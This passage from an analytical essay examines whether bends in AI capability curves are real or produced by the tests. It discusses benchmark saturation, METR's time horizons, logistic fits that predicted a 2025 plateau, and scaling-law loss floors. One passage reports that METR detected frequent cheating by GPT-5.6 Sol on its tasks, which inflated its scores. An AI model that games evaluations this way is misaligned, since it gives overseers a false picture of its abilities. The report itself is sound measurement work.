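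Extrapolating an exponential also depends on a prior. If data can't distinguish a ceiling at 1,000 times today's level from no ceiling, they can't be used to show that growth will continue for ten more doublings. Anyone who extends the line that far implicitly assumes that any ceiling is higher still, and a high R-squared is no better evidence for that assumption than for a ceiling.

Early data can still rule out some low ceilings if the forecaster assumes a shape for the curve. On a logistic curve, a quantity that still grows at 90% or more of its original rate has a ceiling at least ten times its present level, which rules out an inflection point next month. On the curves from *Sigmoids behaving badly* that grow at full speed until halfway to the ceiling, the same observation guarantees only that the ceiling is at least about twice the present level. If growth can stop abruptly, full-speed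 growth today doesn't guarantee even one more doubling.

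## When is a bend in the curve produced by the test?

A plotted curve can bend while AI systems keep improving at the same pace, because the test has run out of questions that they get wrong. Scores only count right answers, so drawing conclusions about ability requires a model of how ability turns into right answers. The item response model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the standard choice:

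P = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

As before, θ is the system's ability, b the question's difficulty and a the sharpness with which the question separates strong systems from weak ones. The system has an even chance when θ equals b. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives

ln(P / (1 - P)) = a(θ - b)

so each extra unit of ability adds the same amount, a, to the log odds. It can't keep adding the same amount to P, which never exceeds 1.

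Suppose AI systems gain one unit of ability every year. The table shows their expected accuracy on two tests with a = 1.5. All the questions on the easier test have difficulty 3, and all on the harder test have difficulty 6.

| Year | Ability | Easier test | Harder test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 2 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 82% | 5% |
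| 5 | 5 | 95% | 18% |
| 6 | 6 | 99% | 50% |

Accuracy on the easier test follows a logistic curve exactly, even though ability rises in a straight line. The yearly gain grows from 4 percentage points to 32 and then shrinks back to 4. An S-curve fitted to these scores would have an inflection point in year 3 and a ceiling of 100%. Both would be correct for the easier test, but in year 6 the same systems would be improving faster on the harder test than in any earlier year.

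A saturated benchmark is therefore not evidence that ability has stopped rising or that it is still rising. In year 7, accuracy on the easier test would stay at 98.9% if ability had stopped rising in year 6, and would reach 99.8% if ability had kept rising. Telling the two apart would take hundreds of error-free questions.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025. The best AI system at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

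The score had risen by about 93 percentage points and could rise by at most 2.4 more, so any curve through these scores has to flatten, whatever happens to AI's mathematical ability.

The estimate of ability also gets less precise near the ceiling. With n questions of equal difficulty, its standard error is roughly 1 / (a × √(nP(1 - P))). For 43 questions and a = 1, that is 0.3 units at a score of 50% and 1.0 at 97.6%. A system that gets 42 of the 43 questions right has an estimated ability 3.7 units above their difficulty, and for a system that gets all 43 right the estimate is infinite.

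#### Faulty questions

If some questions have a wrong answer key, even a perfect system can't reach 100%. The formula becomes

P = c / (1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

where c is the share of questions on which a right answer counts as right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) accompanied a correction that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Not every error causes a right answer to be marked wrong. If every one had, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the uncorrected benchmark, and a forecaster could have mistaken that figure for the limit of AI.

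SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, had a similar flaw in the automatic tests that check whether an AI system's code works. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI audited the 138 problems that AI systems often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, the highest possible score would be about 84%.

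The actual ceiling is less definite, because a faulty test may accept some correct solutions and reject others. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in AI systems' training data. A system that has memorized the expected solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions, so rising scores near the ceiling may partly reflect memorization.

Even a few broken tasks matter when the required success rate is high. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that if broken tasks capped success at 98%, every AI system's estimated 99% time horizon would be zero.

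### The edge of METR's task suite

METR designed its time horizon metric to avoid saturation. As Understanding AI explains, METR put tasks of widely varying difficulty into one benchmark, from factual questions that take a person a few seconds to programming work that takes many hours. METR's formula for the probability of success is an item response model in which ability is the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of the time a person takes, and neither has a maximum.

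The task suite that METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, and none takes people more than 30 hours. Only five take 16 hours or longer, and METR calls measurements in that range "unstable and less meaningful", according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A time horizon beyond the longest tasks is an extrapolation of the fitted success curve. If a system passed every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite.

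When a model nears the limit of what a test can measure, a few tasks or a scoring decision can change the result a lot. In a March research note, METR (2026) recalculated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. The horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a small number of tasks can affect the estimate.

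How cheating was scored made an even bigger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

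Failures on very easy tasks also distort the result. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this performance was strictly better than the real one. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower, and the shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves instead lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

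The longest tasks in a test suite can produce a false acceleration or a false plateau. As a system passes the last of them, its estimated horizon can rise sharply. If faulty scoring made some of them impossible to pass, the estimate could instead stall near their length, no matter how capable systems became.

Marcus objects that the suite is too easy only for measuring 50% horizons, and that it can still measure plenty of progress at 80% or 95%. This is largely right. METR's experiment implies that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was just over an hour, almost four doublings below 16 hours. But METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon isn't an independent check. Kwa notes that better performance on the hardest tasks can even lower the 80% horizon.

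The 16-hour limit applies to the January suite. In November 2026 METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the title continues that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

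### Are all doublings equally hard?

A suite with enough long tasks could still produce bends if some doublings of task length are harder for AI than others. METR's usual analysis assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

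Their first model replaces the straight line with a flexible curve:

ln(P / (1 - P)) = α - β × f(log t)

Here α is the ability of the AI system, t is the human time for the task, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function f is a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces) that must never fall as t increases, and all 26 systems share it. The second model is a full item response model. It also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as does the Bayesian refit in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. It allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated attempts at one task.

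Nguyen and Fithian fitted the models to some families of tasks and used them to predict results on the others. Both models predicted better than a straight-line version on all twelve accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

This is because f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Outside this range, f is close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

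Suppose, as an invented example of a flat stretch, that ability rises by two units a year and each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only a quarter of a unit. The horizon doubles every six months until it reaches 2 minutes, climbs to 30 minutes in about six months (nearly four doublings), and then returns to doubling every six months. Someone who saw only the horizons would report a sharp acceleration followed by a sharp slowdown, although ability rose steadily throughout.

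### Was the speed-up of 2024 and 2025 an artefact?

The dates seem to fit. METR puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 4 minutes, and that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at an hour. The leading AI systems therefore crossed most of the flat stretch between those dates, around when growth seemed to speed up.

But the flat stretch probably explains little of the speed-up in METR's published chart. This is an inference from Nguyen and Fithian's results, since their paper is about estimating horizons, not whether growth accelerated. METR calculated its horizons assuming no flat stretch exists, and they almost exactly match the rescaled abilities from Nguyen and Fithian's second model, with an R-squared of 0.996. METR's chart is therefore close to a chart of ability with its axis labelled in hours, so an acceleration on it is also an acceleration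 in estimated ability.

There is little room here for a high R-squared to conceal a poor fit. The unexplained variation is about 6% of the spread in log horizons, so if that spread is three or four doublings, the fit is typically off by a quarter of a doubling or less. By comparison, the difference between seven-month and four-month doublings is 2.6 doublings over two years.

Growth since early 2025 is outside the flat stretch. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, released just under a year later, the horizon rose from one hour to about twelve, doubling every 3.2 months. This figure is rough because it rests on only two models. Nguyen and Fithian's result undermines the habit of treating every doubling as an equal step, but they explicitly don't challenge the exponential growth in METR's data.

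#### New tasks and noisy task lengths

A change of tasks more likely explains at least part of the speed-up. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 for its January 2026 suite. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two estimates also used somewhat different sets of models. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

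With the old tasks, the 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196. With the new tasks, it ran from 107 to 161 days, which is entirely below that figure. The case for a speed-up since 2023 therefore depends a good deal on the new tasks. The case for a speed-up since 2024 depends on them less, because even the old tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days.

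Errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could also exaggerate recent growth. Most of those lengths are METR's own estimates, and in its March note METR calculated that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR is more likely to have overestimated the tasks with the longest estimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

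If the correction applies only to Opus 4.6 in the comparison above, a 30% reduction lengthens the doubling time from 3.2 months to 3.7. A 60% reduction lengthens it to 5.0 months, which is still shorter than the old trend's seven months.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks by the same factor moves every horizon equally, so it doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more capable people. If it did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and actual growth would be faster than METR's chart shows.

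Combining two kinds of test can also produce a false bend. METR's suite combines 66 very short tasks with 162 mostly longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, the same gain in ability might raise the log odds of success by 1 on the short tasks and by 1.5 on the long ones. An analysis that assumes equal sharpness would then show growth speeding up by half as the leading systems moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The ECI could have a similar problem, because developers wrote many new mathematics and programming benchmarks around the time systems trained for those subjects appeared. The acceleration in both measures is therefore weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would provide.

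### Does any scale of capability have real intervals?

A more radical objection is that no scale can show whether general capability is speeding up or slowing down, because equal distances on the scale don't represent equal amounts of capability. Nobody thinks that a student who scores 60% on a mathematics exam is 50% better at mathematics than one who scores 40%. Ability in an item response model looks more like a real quantity, but its unit depends on the formula. If Θ = exp(θ) and B = exp(b), the model becomes

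P = 1 / (1 + (B/Θ)^a)

This gives the same probability for every system and every question. If ability rises in a straight line when measured as θ, it rises exponentially when measured as Θ, and no test result can show which description is right. METR's formula has this second form, with the horizon as Θ and the human time as B.

Measuring capability in hours of human work doesn't settle whether the test produced a bend. People may need ten times as long for a problem that is only somewhat harder, so exponential growth in hours may reflect human problem-solving as much as AI. METR's estimates were 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later. If hours measured capability directly, that 6.7-hour gain would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined.

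The usual reply is that forecasts can be about concrete tasks. Relabelling the axis doesn't change when an AI system first completes half of a specified set of month-long software projects, so people can check a forecast of that date without agreeing on a unit of capability. But the forecaster still needs a scale to produce the date. In the earlier example, a straight line in hours took four times as long to reach the one-month threshold as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The main argument for the logarithmic scale is that growth on it has been fairly steady for years. That is useful evidence even if the scale has no deeper meaning, but the pattern may not continue.

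The objection weakens predictions of a slowdown more than predictions of a stop, because if AI systems fail the same valid tasks year after year, rescaling the scores cannot show progress.

Concrete tasks also have to resemble the work being forecast. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic because a computer scores them, they involve no other people or AI agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Naam makes a related complaint based on company data about real work. For its November update, METR tried some tasks that call for judgment. In one, AI systems designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. This shows why a forecast about AI research can't simply use the software trend, though it doesn't show a slowdown in software ability.

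### Which bends to distrust

The clearest example of a bend produced by the test is a percentage score that levels off near 100%. This is evidence that ability is levelling off only if scores also level off on harder tests with independently checked questions. A plateau or sudden jump in 50% time horizons near the upper limit of what METR's January suite can measure would be just as unconvincing.

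The speed-up of 2024 and 2025 is harder to dismiss as a product of the test. New tasks and overestimated task lengths may explain part of it, and a difference between short and long tasks might explain more, but the flat stretch explains it poorly. It still seems likely that time horizons have recently grown faster than their earlier rate of doubling every seven months.

Longer tasks could produce the next bend. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the roughly straight relationship between human time and difficulty may not hold beyond the present range of about 30 hours. If each doubling of task length beyond that range added twice as much difficulty as before, a horizon that had doubled every four months would start doubling every eight, even though ability kept rising at the same rate. That slowdown would be real for someone who wants to know when AI can do a month of work, but it would not show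 that AI developers had become worse at improving their systems.

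## What happened when saturating curves were fitted to AI task lengths?

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and an appendix to the paper fits an exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola to the horizons of 11 frontier models released since 2019. The exponential has an R-squared of at least 0.96, and the other two fit poorly. The hyperbola was a natural candidate because it reaches infinity on a finite date, and METR reasons that an AI system able to do every task an expert can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend will have been faster than exponential.

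METR also considered curves with more parameters, including a logistic, but expected them to fit the noise in so few data points. Because the trend showed no sign of levelling off, METR thought it "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether a plateau would come.

This appendix gives no inflection date, at least in the version of the paper that includes OpenAI's o3, and it doesn't rule out a plateau. But Ge, Bastani and Bastani write that METR estimated a logistic curve, found an inflection point far in the future, and ruled out an early plateau for that reason.

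METR tested its exponential on data from outside the fit, though the data came from earlier models. Models from 2023 to 2025, measured on tasks of a minute or more, gave a doubling time of 172 days. METR then wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as well, and the full series since 2019 gave 207 days. The difference is within the margin of error. This supports the exponential as a description of the past, but it isn't evidence against a ceiling.

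METR's method doesn't assume exponential growth either. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, it estimates the horizons without using release dates. But METR's forecast range for when one-month horizons will arrive, which is about two years wide, assumes the exponential trend will continue. METR attributes most of its real uncertainty to future changes in the trend and the differences between its tasks and real work, neither of which the range includes.

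### An inflection point in June 2025

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

h = γ × σ(δ1 × d + δ2), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-x))

where h is the 50% time horizon and d is the release date. The ceiling is γ, and the inflection point is the date on which δ1 × d + δ2 equals zero. They chose the three parameters that made the average squared difference between the curve and the horizons as small as possible. The resulting inflection point, 6 June 2025, is five months before the last model in the data.

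They also built a two-part model, with one curve for a system's base abilities and another for its reasoning, and tried three kinds of curve in it. They compared all the fits by their mean squared error on the horizons, which are in minutes, to judge by the size of the errors:

| Fit | Mean squared error | What the fitting procedure optimised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single S-curve | 27 | Squared error in minutes |
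| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 | Probability of the observed successes and failures |
| METR's exponential | 340 | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon |
| Two-part model, splines | 512 | Probability of the observed successes and failures |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | Probability of the observed successes and failures |

The single S-curve is the only fit in the table that was optimized for the score the table reports, so the gap between 27 and 340 is less decisive than it looks. An exponential fitted to minutes would score at least as well as METR's, and probably much better, but Ge and colleagues don't report one.

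The bottom row shows how little the scores reveal about the shape of growth. The exponential version becomes a single exponential like METR's curve if its reasoning part shrinks to zero, so under the same fitting rule it couldn't fit worse than METR's curve. Its error is more than eight times as large only because the fitting rules differ. Ge and colleagues say their comparison isn't fair, both because the rules differ and because they scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

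### A ceiling of about four hours

The paper doesn't give a value for the curve's ceiling, but its other figures imply that the ceiling is below 315 minutes, or five and a quarter hours. A mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 models gives a total squared error of 411, so the curve can't miss any single model by more than the square root of that, about 20 minutes. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes on the tasks METR used at the time, so the curve was no higher than 157 minutes when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. By then the curve was two months past its inflection point and more than halfway to its ceiling, so the ceiling must be less than twice the curve's height on that date.

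The implied ceiling is probably lower. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025. A curve that passes near both o3 and GPT-5 reaches about 120 minutes on the inflection date, which implies a ceiling of around four hours.

### Minutes or logarithms?

The early inflection point comes mostly from the decision to measure errors in minutes. Suppose a curve misses each of four models by 10%:

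| Model | Horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 seconds | 0.00001 | 0.009 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 0.7 | 0.009 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 39 minutes | 15 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 188 | 0.009 |

When the curve is fitted in minutes, GPT-5 counts 12 times as much as o1 and about 250 times as much as the 2023 version of GPT-4, while GPT-2 hardly counts. The data cover almost seven years, but models from the last year or so determine nearly all of the fit. Their horizons, plotted in minutes, rose roughly in a straight line. The steepest part of an S-curve is also nearly straight, so the fitting procedure matched that part to these models and put the inflection point in the middle of them.

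The curve underestimates earlier models when it is extended backwards. For example, one logistic passes through o1's 39 minutes, with a ceiling of four hours and an inflection point on 6 June 2025. It gives the original GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of about 10 seconds, while METR measured about 4 minutes. It gives GPT-2 a small fraction of a millisecond instead of two seconds. In squared minutes, the GPT-4 error adds about 15 to a total error of 411, and the GPT-2 error adds about 0.001.

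Measuring the errors on a logarithmic scale reverses the result. On that scale, a logistic curve can only bend downwards, because its growth rate falls from the start. METR's data bend slightly upwards, if they bend at all. The doubling time was shorter in 2023–2025 than over the whole period, and o3 was significantly above the long-run trend. The best-fitting logistic for such data has the highest ceiling the fitting program allows, which makes it nearly identical to an exponential.

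Fitting the logarithm of the horizon suits these data better than fitting the horizon in minutes, because METR's uncertainty about a horizon is roughly proportional to the horizon itself. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, runs from about half the estimate to a little over twice it. Least squares in minutes assumes that the typical error is the same number of minutes for every model, so a five-minute error would be as normal for GPT-2's two-second horizon as for GPT-5's two-hour horizon.

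Old models may deserve less weight. GPT-2 may be a poor guide to what happens after 2025, and people planning around AI care about hours of work, not logarithms. But a forecaster who distrusts the old data can drop them and fit the logarithms of the recent horizons. When METR did this with models from 2024 alone, it got a doubling time of about three months, with no sign of a slowdown, though that estimate rests on very few models.

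### What METR measured next

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in the same month as the last model in the fit, and METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes. That is above the curve's likely ceiling, but not above the highest ceiling that the published error allows. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gave the estimate on 3 January, five weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint.

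On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrates the miss with a chart by a commentator called Tenobrus, which marks the next model released after the analysis. But Opus 4.5 gave grounds for doubting the fit before the preprint appeared. In a least-squares fit to task lengths in minutes, Opus 4.5 would also have had more influence than any of the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used.

Later readings come from METR's January 2026 task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% makes a reasonably generous comparison:

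| Model | METR's horizon | Task suite | Likely ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | old | 4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | new | 6.2 hours | 8.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | new | 6.2 hours | 8.1 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | new | 6.2 hours | 8.1 hours |

The Opus 4.5 result alone couldn't show whether the curve was wrong, because its interval on the new suite starts at 170 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached about twice the likely ceiling within a year of the supposed inflection point, and Mythos Preview went further. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain, and excluding the publicly available tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is between the two ceilings. But for the curve to hold, the estimates for both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have to be much too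 high.

Testing the inflection date doesn't require knowing the ceiling. If growth in absolute units peaked in June 2025, horizons should have gained fewer hours per month afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to GPT-5 in August, the best horizon on the new suite rose from one hour to about three and a half, or a little under half an hour per month. Over the next six months, up to Opus 4.6, it gained about 1.4 hours per month. Even the lower estimate for Opus 4.6 gives a gain of about 0.6 hours per month, so the curve was not steepest in June 2025.

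### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

The two-part model is a more serious proposal, and later measurements have treated it better. It takes the form

h = γ1 × B(d) × (1 + γ2 × R(d))

where B and R are S-curves that rise from 0 to 1. B stands for the abilities of the base model, which come from its size, its data and its ordinary training. R stands for reasoning training, and it drops out of the formula for models without it. Because the parts multiply, better reasoning helps a strong base model more than a weak one. Such a product can look roughly exponential while one part takes over from another.

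Ge and colleagues fitted this model directly to the successes and failures on METR's tasks, so the objection about minutes doesn't apply. The base curve's inflection point was on 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and the reasoning curve's is on 6 June 2026. In their interpretation, base models began improving more slowly because making them larger had become too expensive, and reasoning kept overall progress going. Without another breakthrough of similar size, the total would level off.

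The estimated inflection date for reasoning is much less certain than the one for base models. At most seven of the 15 models had reasoning training, and the last of them came out more than six months before that date. The fit is therefore vulnerable to the identifiability problem.

With S-curves in both parts, the model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then falls behind. Measurements from before that date can't show which forecast is more accurate, but they suggest that horizons grew faster than either curve predicted in the half-year after GPT-5. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 4 hours for February 2026, or a little over 6 on the new tasks, while METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12.

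The same trend gives a rough ceiling for the two-part model. The trend reaches about 6 hours in June 2026, when the reasoning curve is halfway up and the base curve is presumably close to its top, so the horizon can grow to slightly more than double that at most. The ceiling is therefore no more than about 13 hours on the old tasks, or 20 on the new ones. Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours" is compatible with that. A clear test would need reliable measurements above 20 hours, which METR's January suite can't provide.

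### How much the paper claims

Ge and colleagues grant that exponential growth may continue. They say they want to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. The failure of the single S-curve barely weakens that argument. If measuring errors differently can move the inflection point from the distant future to the recent past, readers have reason to distrust any inflection date from these data, including 6 June 2025.

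Other passages go further. The abstract says that the data don't support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", and the conclusion says that growth is levelling off or possibly linear. Both claims are about growth in 2025, and the measurements of early 2026 count against them.

A later version appeared as a position paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, replaces the preprint's question with an assertion. The abstract repeats that the inflection point "has already passed" and does not mention Opus 4.5 or any later model. It adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. The best reply to the later data would be that only the two-part model was meant to explain the trend, but the abstract still leads with the single curve.

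### Four curves that fit about equally well

A ceiling fits the data better when it applies to the logarithm of the horizon instead of the horizon itself. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits an item response model to METR's newer tasks and tries four curves for how ability depends on release date. If ability grows linearly, the horizon in hours grows exponentially, as on METR's own scale. A quadratic curve grows faster, and a power law can grow faster or slower, depending on its exponent. The saturating curve is an S-curve with four parameters, two more than the straight line.

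Despite their near-equal scores on left-out observations, the four curves give very different average dates for when horizons will reach each threshold:

| Ability over time | One month, 50% success | One month, 80% success | 125 years, 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | September 2028 | October 2030 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | January 2029 | December 2029 |
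| Power law | January 2028 | June 2029 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from discussions of how long a horizon AI would need to automate programming. The three curves without a ceiling predict dates within a year of each other for one-month tasks at 50% success, and within about two and a half years for 125-year tasks. These differences are small compared with the gap between those curves and the saturating one. Someone who considered all four equally likely beforehand, and took the near-tie in the scores at face value, would still give about a one-in-four chance that horizons never reach a month.

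Among power laws, the data favoured exponents that imply faster-than-exponential growth. An S-curve of ability can also fit these data, because it accelerates until its inflection point and can bend after the speed-up seen so far. A logistic in hours can't match that speed-up. Where the S-curve bends depends heavily on the prior, and the post reports no check of how sensitive its results are to that choice.

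The post also fitted a curve on which ability becomes infinite on a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed in the prior, so the data were no more informative about this extreme than about saturation.

A commenter from METR suspected that adding older models would separate the curves' scores, because METR has data going back to 2019 and the more unusual curves would probably fit the early years badly. The post's author then refitted the curves to all the data, and the scores were even closer together, though the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet put a kink in the trend that none of the smooth curves fitted well.

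The dates for 80% success are less reliable than the others. They refer to a randomly chosen task of the given length, and the post estimates that current 80% horizons on this definition are about a tenth of METR's figures. A statistician who works with METR used the same definition in a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He thinks the disagreement may come from how the two models handle tasks whose human times METR only estimated. The post also acknowledges that its uncertainty ranges for all the dates are too narrow, because it treats the human times as exact.

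### Epoch AI's forecasting test

Epoch AI judged curves by how well they predicted later models. For time horizons, it fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and measured the curve's errors on the models that followed. It then added one observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main score was the average error over the next six months. Epoch AI ran the test on four measures: the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the ECI, the index of mathematical ability, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems.

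On the first three, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line forecast best. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained models much for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change of pace.

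None of the eight candidates has a ceiling, so the test did not compare continued growth with a future plateau. Epoch AI also restricted the quadratic and most of the other smooth curves so that they could speed up but not slow down. Only two candidates, the separate lines for reasoning models and a line with one breakpoint, could have shown a lower slope in the recent data. The results are therefore good evidence that progress accelerated during 2024, but only some evidence against a slowdown that had already begun by early 2026.

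Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues divide progress in much the same way, into models with and without reasoning training. Epoch AI fits a straight line to each group on a logarithmic scale, while the two-part model fits an S-curve to each component. Running both through the same forecasting test would be more informative than the in-sample errors in Ge and colleagues' table. A six-month window would not separate the two if the ceiling were high, but it could show that a ceiling of around four hours was too low. METR's new measurements unintentionally showed this for the single S-curve.

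Such a test would have to treat the newest models carefully, because excluding them can create a false plateau. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper on coding agents, fits straight lines to the logarithms of METR's horizons and, following METR's own rule, leaves out every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. The rule removes unreliable readings, but it also removes the evidence that growth has continued. Suppose horizons keep doubling and METR's estimates scatter by a factor of two around the true values. Once the true horizon passes 16 hours, only models with unusually low estimates stay in the data. The remaining points flatten out just below 16 hours, and a saturating curve fitted to them will level off there. Counting each excluded model as "at least 16 hours" avoids the problem, because the fit then uses the evidence that those models got that far.

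## Does the ceiling of one method put a ceiling on AI?

METR's chart plots models by date, and developers changed model size, training data, methods and budget all at once between one model and the next. A saturating fit is stronger evidence of a ceiling in a controlled experiment, where researchers keep the training recipe fixed, vary only the computing power, and then train for longer to check the prediction. Such experiments find ceilings, and some of the predictions have come true.

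### The floor under the loss

The oldest such experiments are about pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so the ceiling on performance appears as a floor. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a law that researchers call Chinchilla, after one of the models. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives it as

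L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow, but E stays the same. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) identifies E with the entropy of natural text. Even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong about the next word, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

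For language, α was 0.34 and β was 0.28. With these exponents, halving A/N^α takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving B/D^β takes about 12 times as much text. Training uses computing power in proportion to N × D, so each halving of the distance to the floor takes roughly 90 times as much computing power as the last.

The floor almost certainly exists, but its height is hard to measure. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the data only weakly identify the floor, E, because the other coefficients shift to absorb a wrong value. Estimating E after the other coefficients cut the law's error on much larger runs from 2.46% to 0.79% on one dataset and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the same law to a model for particle physics, where theory guarantees a floor above zero, yet the fitted floor was near zero. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy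 Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla law describes the runs it was fitted to well, but its predictions for larger runs get worse the further their computing power exceeds that of the fitted runs.

The floor also depends on the training and test text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines it as the lowest loss that a model trained on one dataset can reach on another. Different training text can therefore lower the floor on the same test.

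#### Why a floor in loss isn't a limit on usefulness

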